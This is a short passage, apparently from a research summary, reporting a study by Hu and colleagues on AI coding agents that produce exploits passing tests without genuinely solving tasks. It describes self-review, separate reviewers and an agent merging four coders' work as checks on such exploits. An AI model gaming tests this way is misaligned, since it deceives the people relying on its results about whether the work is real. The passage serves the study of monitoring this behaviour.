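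Reviews helped here too. Asking agents to check their own work reduced the number of exploits for every model tested, though most models still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most exploits, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that a program had passed the tests, which is a good reason to hide the score from them.

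Hu and colleagues also had an agent combine the work of four coders, one of which used exploits, into a final program. The final program was almost never an exploit if at least one of the other three coders had passed the tests, but the exploit sometimes survived if none of them had.
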